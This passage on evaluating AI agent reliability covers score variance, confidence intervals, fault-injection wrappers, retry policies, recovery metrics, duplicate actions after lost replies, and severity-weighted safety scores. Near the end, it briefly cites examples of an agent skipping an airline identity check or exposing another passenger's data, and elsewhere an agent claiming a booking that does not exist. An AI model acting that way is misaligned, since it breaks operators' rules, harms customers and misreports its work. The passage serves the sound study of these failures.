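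Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found even more variation on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, so it solved about 42% in some runs and failed them in others. Over three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 70.2% of tasks on average and 61.2% in all three.

Some of this variation came from vague instructions, which an agent may interpret as the designers intended on one run and differently on the next. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. They took the extra detail from the scoring scripts, so the rewritten tasks may also have been easier. The average success rate rose by almost as much, from 57.6% to 68.1%.

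### The uncertainty in a measured gap

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. If a developer publishes the best of several passes, the nominal score is partly due to luck, and the gap looks larger than it is.

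A fault test compares two such scores, each with its own error. Suppose a tester makes $n = 40$ independent runs with working tools and another 40 with faults, and the agent succeeds in 95% and about 88% of them. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical random error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}+\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{40}+\frac{0.88\times0.12}{40}} \approx 0.062.$$

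A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here it runs from about −5 to 19 points, so the faults could have no effect or could cause almost a fifth of all runs to fail. The ratio of the scores is also inconclusive, at 0.93 with an interval from 0.81 to 1.06, which includes 1, or no difference. The small sample in Gupta's ReliabilityBench makes its results similarly uncertain.

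With about 120 runs per condition, the confidence interval around an observed 7-point difference would just exclude zero. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the tester would need about 245. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many runs, so small improvements take many runs to confirm. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine passes through the benchmark, and a 1-point gain takes about 36 (reported in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, 2026).

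The standard error formula fails when every run succeeds, because it gives an error of zero. An agent with a true success rate of 92.8% would still pass 40 runs out of 40 about one time in twenty. Many agents score close to 100% on easy tasks, so a tester should use a method designed for proportions near 100%, such as an exact binomial interval.

### Testing both conditions on the same tasks

A tester can get a narrower interval from the same number of runs by giving the agent the same tasks in both conditions and comparing the results task by task. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once with working tools and once with faults:

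| | Passes with faults | Fails with faults |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes with working tools** | 87 | 8 |
| **Fails with working tools** | 1 | 4 |

The scores are again 95% and 88%. If the two sets of runs had used unrelated tasks, the interval would be −0.7 to 14.7 points. In the paired comparison, the 91 tasks with the same result in both conditions add nothing to the difference. With $b = 8$ tasks lost and $c = 1$ gained, the standard error is

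$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.029,$$

and the interval narrows to between 1.3 and 12.7 points. McNemar's test uses the same two counts. Its statistic, $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, is 5.4 here, which exceeds the usual threshold of 3.84.

Pairing helps because some tasks are hard for the agent in both conditions. It doesn't help with an agent like C, whose chance of success is the same on every task. If such an agent scored 95% without faults and 88% with them, chance and the faults together would make it lose about 11 tasks and gain about 4, and the paired interval would be as wide as the unpaired one.

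Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues applied McNemar's test to the number of tasks an agent solved in all three runs. After cosmetic changes to the desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 20 fewer tasks in all three runs, a statistically significant drop. They also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the number of successes on each task and so also counts a change from one success in three to two. With clearer instructions, Kimi 2.5 solved nine more tasks in all three runs. This gain was not significant under McNemar's test, but the Wilcoxon test detected an improvement.

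Both tests compare losses with gains. Counting only the tasks that an agent passed before and failed with faults would exaggerate the damage, since the agent would have failed some of them on a second clean run. In Lee's data, for a randomly chosen successful run, another run by the same model on the same task fails 32% of the time. So if a third of previously solved tasks failed in a fault test, the faults might have had no effect. Testers can measure this baseline failure rate by repeating the clean condition.

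An average score can hide changes in individual test results between runs. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one agent five times. The agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

### Repeated runs of the same task

The 40 runs in the earlier example were independent, but a tester might run eight tasks five times each. Repeated runs of one task tend to have the same result, so the tester learns less about other tasks from them than from runs of new tasks. With agent D, the tester learns nothing new from running a task a second time.

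Milletarì and Kundu, who work at Microsoft, published a framework for this problem in November 2026. It has three levels: scenarios such as retail or banking, tasks within a scenario, and runs of each task. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, the variance of the average score $\bar p$ is

$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{MN},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success probabilities across tasks. The second term comes from variation between runs and shrinks with more runs. The first comes from having tested only some of the possible tasks, and only more tasks will reduce it. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave 2.5 points, which made the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

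The standard error of GPT-5.5's airline score depends on which tasks a claim covers. For a claim about those 26 tasks only, the first term drops out and the standard error is about 2.9 points. For a claim about airline tasks in general, it is about 6.9 points, if the 26 are a fair sample of them. Treating the 78 runs as independent gives 4.6 points, which is wrong for both claims. The smaller error is suitable for a developer checking whether a change helped on a particular benchmark, but an airline whose passengers make other requests needs the larger one and has to weight the tasks by how often they occur.

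The same reasoning applies to a gap. Let $\delta_i$ be the drop in the probability of success that faults cause on task $i$, from $p_{i,0}$ to $p_{i,1}$. If the agent makes $N$ runs of every task in each condition, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{measured gap}) = \frac{\text{Var}(\delta_i)}{M}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_{i,0}(1-p_{i,0})+p_{i,1}(1-p_{i,1})]}{MN}.$$

The first term now depends on how unevenly faults affect the tasks, and no longer on how difficult the tasks are. If faults ruin a few tasks and don't affect the rest, a tester needs many tasks to estimate the average loss, no matter how many times the agent repeats each one.

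Milletarì and Kundu used their framework to compare a language model before and after extra training. On 104 booking tasks, the success rate rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. Treating these as separate samples would give the 9.3-point difference a standard error of 4.8 points, but they report a paired standard error of 1.1. Using the same tasks for both versions explains part of the reduction. However, with 20 runs per task, variation between runs would by itself produce a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the reported figure seems to leave out how much the effect of training varied between tasks. That variation may be substantial, because the success rate rose on 62 tasks and fell on 24.

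The gain also varied by scenario, from 3.9 points in retail to 14.5 in banking support. Milletarì and Kundu apply the variance formula again, with scenarios in place of tasks, to generalise beyond the scenarios tested. A fault test that covers only one scenario, such as airline bookings, can't show how much the gap would differ in retail or banking, even with thousands of runs.

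## How faults are injected into a test

To compare an agent's results with and without faults, testers cause faults deliberately, a method called fault injection. They usually put a thin layer of software, called a wrapper, between the agent and its tools and have it alter some of the results the tools return. Small details of the wrapper can have a large effect on the measured gap. In a protocol published by Rabanser and colleagues, the agent sees a fault in 19% of ten-call runs if the wrapper retries failed calls, and in 89% if the agent does.

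### From hardware tests to tool wrappers

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between agents, notes that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to study by watching a live system. Engineers therefore inject faults instead of waiting for them to occur. Early injection tools imitated hardware faults by changing the state of a computer's memory and processor. Later tools worked at the boundary between programs, for example by making a library function return an error code to test whether the calling program could handle it. Microsoft's *Fault Injection Testing*, a guide for software engineers, recommends the method because modern applications depend on many networks and outside services, and a failure in one can spread to the components around it.

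Netflix applied the idea to live systems with its Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures in production to check that the service survived them. The practice became known as chaos engineering, and Gupta cites it as the model for ReliabilityBench. Engineers can now inject faults with a few lines of configuration. An example in HashiCorp's *Fault Injection*, a manual page for software that connects services, returns error 503 for 5% of the responses from a billing service.

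Chaos engineering mostly acts on servers and networks, which is too coarse for some of the faults that matter to agents. Shutting down a server can't make a flight search return a normal-looking record with the wrong arrival time. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) therefore injects faults where the agent's chosen action becomes a tool call, using an early wrapper that requires no changes to the agent or the tools. It imitates four kinds of failure: the tool rejects the call, responds late, never responds or returns a wrong result. The wrong result can be slightly off, such as a shifted number, or obviously garbled.

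Iannillo had three OpenAI models attempt five short tasks, three times with each fault, for 225 runs in total. Every fault lasted the whole run.

| Fault | Correct runs out of 45 | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Late answer | 45 | None |
| Garbled result | 37 | Wrong answer (7 runs) |
| Rejected call | 31 | Wrong answer (9 runs) |
| Slightly wrong result | 20 | Wrong answer (24 runs) |
| No answer | 15 | Out of time (28 runs) |

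Some of these figures depend heavily on the test's design. Late tool responses did no harm because each run had a generous limit of 60 seconds. In all 15 correct runs with a tool that never responded, the agent had not called that tool, so those runs don't show how an agent handles a tool that hangs. One task, for example, was to convert 150 euros into dollars at a given rate, which the models could do without a calculator.

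### The injection algorithm

Lewandowska (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, and Gupta both publish the basic algorithm as pseudocode. Let $\delta$ be the probability of a fault on any one call, and let $w(f)$ be the share of faults that are of type $f$. Combining the two versions gives these steps:

1. The agent chooses a tool and its arguments.
2. The wrapper draws a random number between 0 and 1.
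3. If the number is at least $\delta$, the wrapper runs the tool and returns the true result.
4. Otherwise, the wrapper picks a fault type, choosing type $f$ with probability $w(f)$.
5. If the fault is an error such as a timeout, the wrapper returns an error message without running the tool.
6. If the fault affects the data, the wrapper runs the tool, changes the result and returns the changed version.
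7. The wrapper records the step, the fault and what the agent received.
8. The agent reads the result, and the process starts again from line 1 until the task ends or the agent reaches a step limit.

When $\delta$ is zero, every call follows line 3, and the test should reproduce the nominal score. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) checked this for MCP-Injector, their wrapper for any tool that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They ran each task both without the wrapper and with a version of it that changed nothing, and none of the 18 comparisons showed a significant difference.

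Line 5 doesn't change the database because the tool never runs, so an agent can repeat a timed-out booking without risking a double booking. To test for double bookings, a wrapper would have to run the tool and then discard its reply. Lewandowska's version never runs the tool when it injects a fault, even for faults that affect the data.

Gupta's version chooses between lines 5 and 6 based on whether a retry can clear the fault, not whether the fault produces an error message. A suspended account, for instance, produces an explicit error that no retry can fix. The algorithm as printed would send this fault to line 6, so the tool would run, and might change the database, before the agent received the error denying it access.

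The published versions also make a new random draw on every call, regardless of earlier faults. When $\delta$ is 0.2, an agent that repeats a call after a "permanent" fault finds a working tool four times out of five, so the test rewards retrying even where it should be useless. MCP-Injector avoids this by giving each fault a schedule, so that a permanent fault recurs on every later call that matches it. It also has intermittent faults, which come and go over several calls.

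The record in line 7 shows which runs contained a fault, but testers may need more to interpret a failure. *SSCBench* (2026), which examines how much such tests can prove, notes that two runs can have the same fault and outcome even though the agent had different evidence in each. For example, a search might return an outdated arrival time in both runs, leading the agent to book the wrong flight. In one run, the hold tool then returns the correct time and the agent overlooks it. In the other, no later result contradicts the search. Testers need the full sequence of tool results to tell whether the agent overlooked the evidence or had no chance to notice the fault.

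### Random faults or fixed ones

Because the algorithm gives every call the same chance of a fault, tasks that need more calls tend to have more faults. If 20% of calls fail, a run with two calls has a 36% chance of at least one fault, and a run with five calls has a 67% chance. In ReliabilityBench, one type of agent averaged about two tool calls on scheduling tasks and about five on travel tasks. A larger drop in success on the travel tasks could therefore occur because more of those runs had a fault, even if recovering from a fault was equally easy in both kinds of task.

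The alternative is to choose in advance where the fault occurs. The test system in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) intercepts the first call to a tool chosen for each task, then applies a persistence rule to later calls. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) lets testers trigger faults by tool name, call number or a pattern in the arguments, or at random.

Fixed faults use test runs more efficiently. If faults ruin half of the runs they reach, the success rate falls by half when every run contains a fault, but by less than 10% when only 19% of runs do. The smaller drop takes many more runs to tell apart from chance. However, the result of a test with fixed faults depends on the step the tester picked. In the rebooking task, a timeout on the flight search requires one extra call, whereas a timeout on the confirmation could lead to a double booking. Such a test also can't show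 how often faults occur, because the tester has decided that in advance.

Neither method guarantees that a fault reaches the agent. Iannillo and colleagues set up 450 runs to inject faults, but no fault occurred in 55 of them, including 17 in which the agent answered without calling any tool. Faults cut the average task-completion score by 60% across all 450 runs and by 67% when those 55 were left out. The higher figure is closer to the damage a fault does once it occurs. But the excluded runs may differ in other ways, such as having easier tasks, so testers should report both figures.

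### Whether the agent can still succeed

A broken tool can make a task impossible. If the only flight search is down for the whole run, every agent will fail, and the test can't tell a careful agent from a careless one. ToolBench-X avoids this by keeping every task solvable. Tian and colleagues gave it five types of fault, which they call hazards:

| Hazard | What goes wrong | A way to the correct answer |
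|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation, for example because a field has a new name or unit. | Work out what the tool now does and convert the result. |
| Invocation error | The agent makes a suitable call, but software on the way to the tool drops or changes an argument. | Check the required inputs and rebuild the call. |
| Execution failure | A valid call reaches the tool, which then times out or crashes. | Retry a limited number of times or use another tool. |
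| Output drift | The value is right but arrives in an unexpected form, such as inside another field. | Extract the value and put it in the required format. |
| Cross-source conflict | Several tools return incomplete or contradictory information. | Check each source and resolve the differences. |

Tian and colleagues had a language model write the faults into the code of each tool instead of using a wrapper. They then ran each task automatically along the clean path and the expected recovery path. Of 1,250 candidate tasks, 1,142 passed the recovery check. Five reviewers spent a total of 800 hours examining tasks, and the final benchmark has 1,106.

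Each task has only one type of hazard, chosen to suit its structure, so the scores for different hazards come from different tasks. If agents do worse on invocation errors than on output drift, part of the reason may be that the tasks with invocation errors are harder. Putting several hazards into the same task would give a fairer comparison, but Tian and colleagues decided against it because not every hazard makes sense in every task.

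ToolMisuseBench shows what can happen without a recovery check. Sigdel and Baral tested three simple rule-based programs on it, all without a language model. All three succeeded on about half of the tasks with timeouts or changed tool formats and on none of those with rate limits or authorization faults. Sigdel and Baral checked that each task record was complete and consistent, but they list no check that the task could still be done. The programs may have failed every task in the last two groups because they were too simple or because some of the tasks were impossible.

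Benchmarks like ToolBench-X guarantee a recovery path, which makes failures easier to attribute to the agent but leaves out real outages that have no workaround. If 2% of an airline's requests meet such an outage, those requests fail whichever agent the airline uses, and the benchmark does not count those failures.

### Replaying the same faults

ToolMisuseBench makes every fault repeatable, which keeps the luck of random faults out of comparisons between agents. Each of its 6,800 tasks specifies which faults occur, what triggers them, and how many steps, tool calls and retries the agent is allowed. The tools are simulations that run offline and always behave the same way. Even the "random" faults are generated from a fixed starting number, called a seed, so an agent that repeats the same calls meets the same faults. A developer can change one retry rule, rerun the tasks and attribute any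 difference to that rule, as long as the agent behaves consistently.

Replay is less exact when agents make different calls. If a wrapper takes random numbers in order from a fixed list, one extra search by an agent uses up a number meant for the next tool, and every later fault may move. Iannillo and colleagues state that the faults in MCP-Injector depend on the seed and the agent's earlier calls. In ToolBench-X, each fault depends on the task, the tool's name, the position of the call and a seed. If the position counts only calls to the same tool, an extra search would not change the faults in a booking tool.

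Agents tested with the same seeds may still get different faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* uses one set of seeds for all the recovery methods it compares, but it also uses each method's name to calculate the faults, so two methods could get different faults at the same step. The methods would still get faults equally often on average, but the differences between individual faults would remove some of the benefit of testing on the same tasks.

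### Who does the retrying

Rabanser and colleagues inject faults of seven types into 20% of the API and tool calls that pass through the wrapper. Up to three recovery attempts follow each fault, with success chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The pause after each failed attempt grows from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds.

In the published pseudocode, these attempts take place inside the wrapper. Of every 1,000 calls, 800 have no fault. Of the other 200, 60 recover on the first attempt, 70 on the second and 49 on the third. In all these cases the agent receives the normal result after a delay of at most 0.3 seconds. Only 21 calls return a fault to the agent:

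$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021.$$

The probability that the agent sees at least one fault in a run of ten calls is then

$$1 - (1-0.021)^{10} \approx 0.19.$$

About 81% of ten-call runs would look to the agent like runs without faults, apart from short delays. This figure is calculated from the pseudocode, not measured.

The text accompanying the pseudocode describes a different procedure, in which the agent may retry the operation up to three times. If that is correct, the agent sees every injected fault, and the chance that it sees at least one over ten operations is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. The code in hal-harness, the public repository used for the experiments, would show which description is correct.

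A good score means less if the wrapper retries failed calls than if the agent does. Suppose the pseudocode is right and the wrapper retries them. An agent that fails every run in which it sees a fault would still keep about 81% of its nominal score on ten-call tasks, giving it a fault-robustness ratio of about 0.81. If the agent does the retrying, its ratio would be only 0.11. Princeton University lists ratios from 0.81 to 1.00 for 15 agents and concludes on its tracker that agents handle technical failures gracefully, but under the pseudocode the wrapper would have handled most of those failures.

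The wrapper's retries also make some fault types extremely rare. The table gives each type's share and, according to the pseudocode, the average number of calls needed for the agent to see one.

| Fault type | Share of injected faults | Calls per fault seen by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% | 160 |
| Server error (500) | 25% | 190 |
| Too many requests (429) | 20% | 240 |
| Network failure | 15% | 320 |
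| Incomplete data | 5% | 950 |
| Malformed response | 3% | 1,600 |
| Empty response | 2% | 2,400 |
| **All types** | **100%** | **48** |

Suppose a tester runs the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench five times each, with ten calls per run. The agent would encounter about 27 faults in 1,300 calls, but probably no more than one would be an empty response, so the test would provide almost no evidence about how the agent handles empty responses. The list of faults also includes none that return a complete, well-formed result with a wrong value, such as an outdated arrival time. At least 90% of the injected faults are explicit.

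A comment in the pseudocode describes a fault as permanent if it persists through all three attempts, but the next call gets a new random draw. An agent that sees such a fault and repeats the call once would therefore succeed 97.9% of the time.

Retrying inside the wrapper can be realistic, since many real scaffolds retry a failed call before the model sees the error. A test of the whole system should include those retries, but they should come from the scaffold that the operator will use. If the wrapper adds its own retries, the test can't show how an agent without a retry system would handle the failure.

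Limits on retries and rounds also affect the result. In ToolMisuseBench, a run ends when the agent exceeds its retry allowance. In ToolBench-X, the instructions allow at most one retry of each failed tool unless the agent has received a hint. A run lasts at most ten rounds, with one action in each. Most tasks have four tools, so calling each once and giving the answer takes five rounds and leaves five for recovery. An agent that needs six rounds to recover would fail such a task, even if a real customer would have been willing to wait.

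### How realistic the frequencies are

Testers mostly choose the fault rates in these tests themselves. Rabanser and colleagues use 20%, and their protocol gives no data to support that rate or the shares of the seven fault types. Gupta defines levels of up to 30%. Lewandowska uses 30% as the standard rate and also tests rates from 10% to 50%.

A high fault rate reduces the number of test runs needed, and a tester could in principle correct for it afterwards by giving less weight to the runs with faults. But a high rate also makes it more common for a run to contain several faults. If 20% of calls fail and the agent sees every fault, 70% of the ten-call runs with a fault contain more than one. At a rate of 1%, only about 4% do. An agent that can recover from one timeout may run out of steps after three, so the test could underestimate its success rate on a service where faults usually occur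 one at a time. Real faults can also cluster, whereas the basic algorithm treats each call separately.

Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads from the public code repositories of 1,774 MCP tool projects. They used a language model to sort the threads by the type and persistence of the failure. Two researchers classified 117 of the threads by hand to check the method, and they agreed closely with each other. Explicit errors make up 71.2% of the mix, wrong, malformed or slightly damaged results 19.1%, and delays and missing replies 9.7%. The 19.1% is nearly twice the share of faulty results in the mix used by Rabanser and colleagues, where incomplete, malformed and empty responses together make up 10%.

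The figures for persistence look less reliable. In the mix, 91.3% of faults are permanent and only 0.75% are transient, yet a year earlier Iannillo had written that most incidents in production are transient. Both can be true, because people report bugs that keep coming back but rarely open a discussion about a timeout that cleared on the next attempt. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and describe their mix as a stress test. They also compare it with software faults from 18 space missions, of which 61.4% were consistently reproducible. That comparison suggests that lasting faults are common, but it doesn't support a share as high as 91.3%.

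How long faults last determines which skill a test rewards. A test with mostly permanent faults favours an agent that looks for another tool. In the protocol of Rabanser and colleagues, almost any fault clears on a retry, so an agent that only ever retries would do very well. The two agents could therefore rank differently in the two tests.

Individual faults can also be unrealistic even when the share of each fault type is realistic. MCP-Injector imitates a small mistake by replacing random characters and an incorrect result by substituting words, and its designers set the strength of these changes by hand. A random character in a flight number may be easier to notice than a plausible but outdated arrival time. The threads show how often people reported each type of fault, not how often it occurs in calls. A bug that breaks thousands of calls and a bug that breaks one can each produce a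 single thread, so an operator can't convert these shares into a fault rate for its own service.

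## What counts as success after a fault

A fault test also needs a rule for which runs pass. The simplest choice is to keep the rule from the clean test. In τ-bench, this would mean the final database must still match a single target state. However, a fault can change which outcome is correct.

Suppose the hold tool keeps returning an error for the flight in the target, so the agent books a different one that lands at 5:40 p.m. The passenger arrives before 6 p.m. as requested, but the run fails because the database doesn't match the target.

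Suppose the booking system is down for the whole run. The agent tells the passenger that it can't change the flight and passes the request to staff. No agent could have made the change, yet this run scores zero, the same as a run in which the agent claims to have booked a seat that doesn't exist.

The agent can also do harm while trying to recover. For example, if the reply to a confirmation never arrives, the agent may repeat the confirmation and book a second seat. An exact comparison of the final state with the target catches this, but a looser check that the passenger has a seat on a suitable flight doesn't. If the agent later cancels the extra seat, the run may pass even the exact comparison, although the passenger has paid twice in the meantime.

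### Recovery rate and recovery cost

ToolMaze adds two measures to the task success rate. The recovery rate is the share of runs hit by a fault in which the agent responds with a valid recovery:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\sum_\tau I_{\text{recov}}(\tau)\,I_{\text{pert}}(\tau)}{\sum_\tau I_{\text{pert}}(\tau)}.$$

For each run $\tau$, $I_{\text{pert}}$ is 1 if the fault reached the agent, and $I_{\text{recov}}$ is 1 if the agent recovered. Zhu and colleagues count three responses as recovery: retrying after a transient fault, switching to another path, and stopping when the task has become impossible. A run can count as a recovery even if the agent fails the rest of the task.

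The recovery cost measures wasted calls. Let $c$ be the number of tool calls the agent makes between the first faulty result and the end of the task, and let $c^*$ be the smallest number that would have been enough. With $I_{\text{succ}}$ equal to 1 if the task succeeds, the cost of a run is

$$C(\tau) = 1 - \frac{c^*}{\max(c,\,c^*)}\,I_{\text{succ}}(\tau).$$

A run that takes the shortest path costs 0 and a failed run costs 1.

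Suppose the hold tool returns error 503 once. The shortest recovery takes three calls: hold the seat again, confirm it and send the email. The agent instead repeats the search, holds the seat, confirms it, looks up the reservation to check it and sends the email, which is five calls. The run counts as recovered, and its cost is $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$. The sensible lookup raises the cost as much as the pointless search. If the agent had forgotten the email, the run would still count as recovered, but its cost would be 1.

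The recovery rate excludes runs in which the agent never encountered the fault. An agent that fails during the flight search may never call the broken hold tool, so its failure doesn't show how it handles a broken tool.

ToolMaze's published recovery cost is an average over all runs, and it counts runs the fault didn't reach as zero. An agent can look more efficient because it encountered fewer faults. On 100 tasks with a permanent silent fault and no alternative tool, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5-397B each succeeded once, but their recovery costs were 0.92 and 0.79. The published percentages imply that the fault reached GLM-5.1 in 93 runs and Qwen3.5-397B in only 80. The average over only those runs is 0.99 for both models.

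If testers leave out runs in which the fault never reached the agent, two agents' recovery rates can also come from different tasks. Testers should therefore compare the agents on tasks where the fault reached both.

### When stopping is the right response

Some ToolMaze tasks have only one path to the answer. If a tool on that path fails permanently, the run succeeds only if the agent stops and reports the problem. The rule is reasonable, but it means the scores with and without faults measure different things.

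Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 87% of these tasks with working tools and succeeded in 6% of them with explicit permanent faults. The 81-point difference is hard to interpret because success meant completing the task in the first test and properly refusing it in the second. If success had required completion in both, every agent would have scored zero with these faults, which made the tasks impossible to complete. An agent that always gave up at the step where the faults occur would score zero on the clean test and 100% on the faulty one, so faults would appear to improve its performance.

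The agent's instructions also affect this score. Zhu and colleagues' standard prompt told agents to complete every part of the request and did not mention stopping. A second prompt warned that tools might fail and told agents to stop and report the failed step if no approach worked. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on the same tasks rose to 21%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 9% to 60%. Some of the low scores under the standard prompt therefore occurred because it had not told agents to stop and report the failed step.

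The rule is also strict about what counts as stopping. In one published example, a model failed because it called later tools after the permanent error. By that standard, an agent that emailed the passenger about the outage might fail, because the email tool comes after the broken one.

A correct refusal is better than a false confirmation, but it still leaves work for the airline's staff. Reporting completed tasks and correct refusals separately lets an operator decide how much a refusal is worth. It also keeps the completion rate comparable with the nominal score.

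### When an action takes effect but the reply is lost

The double booking is an example of a non-atomic failure. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, call a tool atomic if its reply always matches what happened, so that every action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. They describe four ways in which real tools break this rule:

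- **Timeout after dispatch:** the service receives the request and may carry it out, but the reply doesn't arrive in time.
- **Delayed visibility:** the action works, but a lookup still returns the old data for a while.
- **Partial success:** only some of the intended changes happen.
- **Stale conflict:** the action fails because another process has changed the data since the agent last read it.

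In August 2026, Mansoor and colleagues published a test of a wrapper that deals with such failures. After an unclear result, the wrapper checks whether the action has taken effect and, if it hasn't, retries at most once. It also attaches an idempotency key to each request, an identifier that lets the service recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. The baseline agent had no such protection, and its prompt told it to retry failed calls without checking.

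One small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, attempted two tasks in a simulated environment. To activate a customer, it had to create a record, set its status to active and send exactly one welcome message. To record an invoice, it had to update a row, create a matching record and set its status. At each of three fault levels, the model ran each task 25 times with the wrapper and 25 times without it, for 300 runs. The probability of a timeout after dispatch rose from 5% at the low level to 35% at the high level, and the other three failures also became more common.

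| Task and fault level | Success, baseline | Success, wrapped | Runs with duplicates, baseline | Runs with duplicates, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

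The wrapper greatly improved task success on customer activation and made almost no difference to it on invoices, but it sharply cut duplicate actions on both tasks. With only 25 runs per condition, the reductions on the customer task at the low and medium levels narrowly missed statistical significance.

The success rule can't have counted every duplicate action as a failure, because at the high fault level the wrapped agent passed all 25 customer runs even though five contained a duplicate. If any duplicate had meant failure, the wrapped agent would have scored 80% on both tasks at that level. The baseline would have scored at most 28% on customers and 24% on invoices, so the wrapper would have made a large difference on both tasks.

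A separate experiment on the customer task seems to have used the stricter rule. The baseline succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. A version that checked but never retried succeeded in 80% and produced duplicates in 20%, while the full wrapper succeeded in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. The two rates add up to 100% for each version, as they would if duplicates were the only failures. The version that never retried did at least as well as the full wrapper, perhaps because each retry is another chance to create a duplicate.

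The baseline agent was instructed to retry blindly, so these results measure how much damage blind retries can do, not how often agents make them. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models that were told to perform each action exactly once. A hidden ledger recorded every action that took effect across 25,930 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol completed about 100% of tasks with faults under the ordinary success rule, but 77% and 79% when a run also had to contain no duplicates. Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it, because a customer who gets a refund for a double charge was still charged twice.

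The strongest models usually checked whether an action had gone through before retrying it. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the original request was still being processed. In the second case, the check found no completed action, such as a booking, so the agent sent the request again and both requests went through.

Li proves that checking alone can't guarantee that an agent completes a task without creating a duplicate. The agent can't distinguish a request that will never run from one that will run late until the late one takes effect, so it has to behave the same way in both cases. If it always completes the task when the original request never runs, it must retry at some point, and that retry creates a duplicate whenever the original is late by long enough. The agent can avoid this problem if it knows the longest possible delay and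 can wait that long, or if the service accepts an idempotency key and the retry reuses the original one.

A retry can turn out well by luck. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) replays each decision in every situation that fits what the agent saw. A timeout followed by an empty lookup could mean that the request never ran, is still running, or finished but isn't visible yet. Without a valid key, a retry is right in the first situation but creates a duplicate in the other two. The benchmark separately scores whether the evidence justified the retry, how many times the action took effect, and whether the agent finished recovering.

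Counting correct endings gives an agent credit for unjustified retries that happen to work. In one condition, 40 decisions by the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna produced 120 replays, of which 41 ended correctly, but 11 of those 41 were unjustified retries that worked only because the original request had never run. Counting only duplicates is also inadequate, because an agent that never retries gets a perfect score. Luna caused no duplicates in two other conditions, but it completed a safe recovery in 39 of 40 decisions in one and only 22 of 40 in the other.

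Luck can similarly affect results in *FinalityBench* (2026), which tests agents on payments. It contains pairs of cases that look identical when the agent must decide whether to go ahead, although one payment will settle and the other will fail. Since most payments settle, plain accuracy rewards an agent that always goes ahead.

It is also hard to tell from a completion rate how an agent handled an ambiguous reply. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), agents reached the goal in 70 of 180 clean runs (39%) on tasks that changed data, and in 81 of 360 runs (23%) set up to include an ambiguous reply. The drop could come from blind retries, giving up too early, or both. The ambiguous reply occurred in 310 of the 360 runs, and in only 60 of those 310 did the agent successfully call a designated lookup tool before any successful repeat of the action.

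### Rule violations and their severity

An agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule, as with the unconfirmed return in τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller offered a booking reference.

They measure such problems with two scores. Compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$, is the share of tasks without a violation. For each task with a violation, they take the worst one and give it a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high. The harm score, $S_{\text{harm}}$, is 1 minus the average of these weights. The two combine into a safety score:

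$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - (1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}}).$$

Suppose that in 100 tasks an agent commits one high-severity violation, such as exposing another passenger's data to a caller. Its compliance is 0.99 and its harm score is 0, so its safety score is 0.99.

Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate constraint and keep this score out of their overall reliability average, because the average would hide rare, severe harm. If the agent scored 0.80 on each of the three other dimensions (consistency, predictability and robustness), including its safety score of 0.99 would raise its average to about 0.85. But the safety score can also hide severe harm, since an agent with four low-severity violations in 100 tasks gets 0.99 too. An operator also needs to see the number of severe violations.

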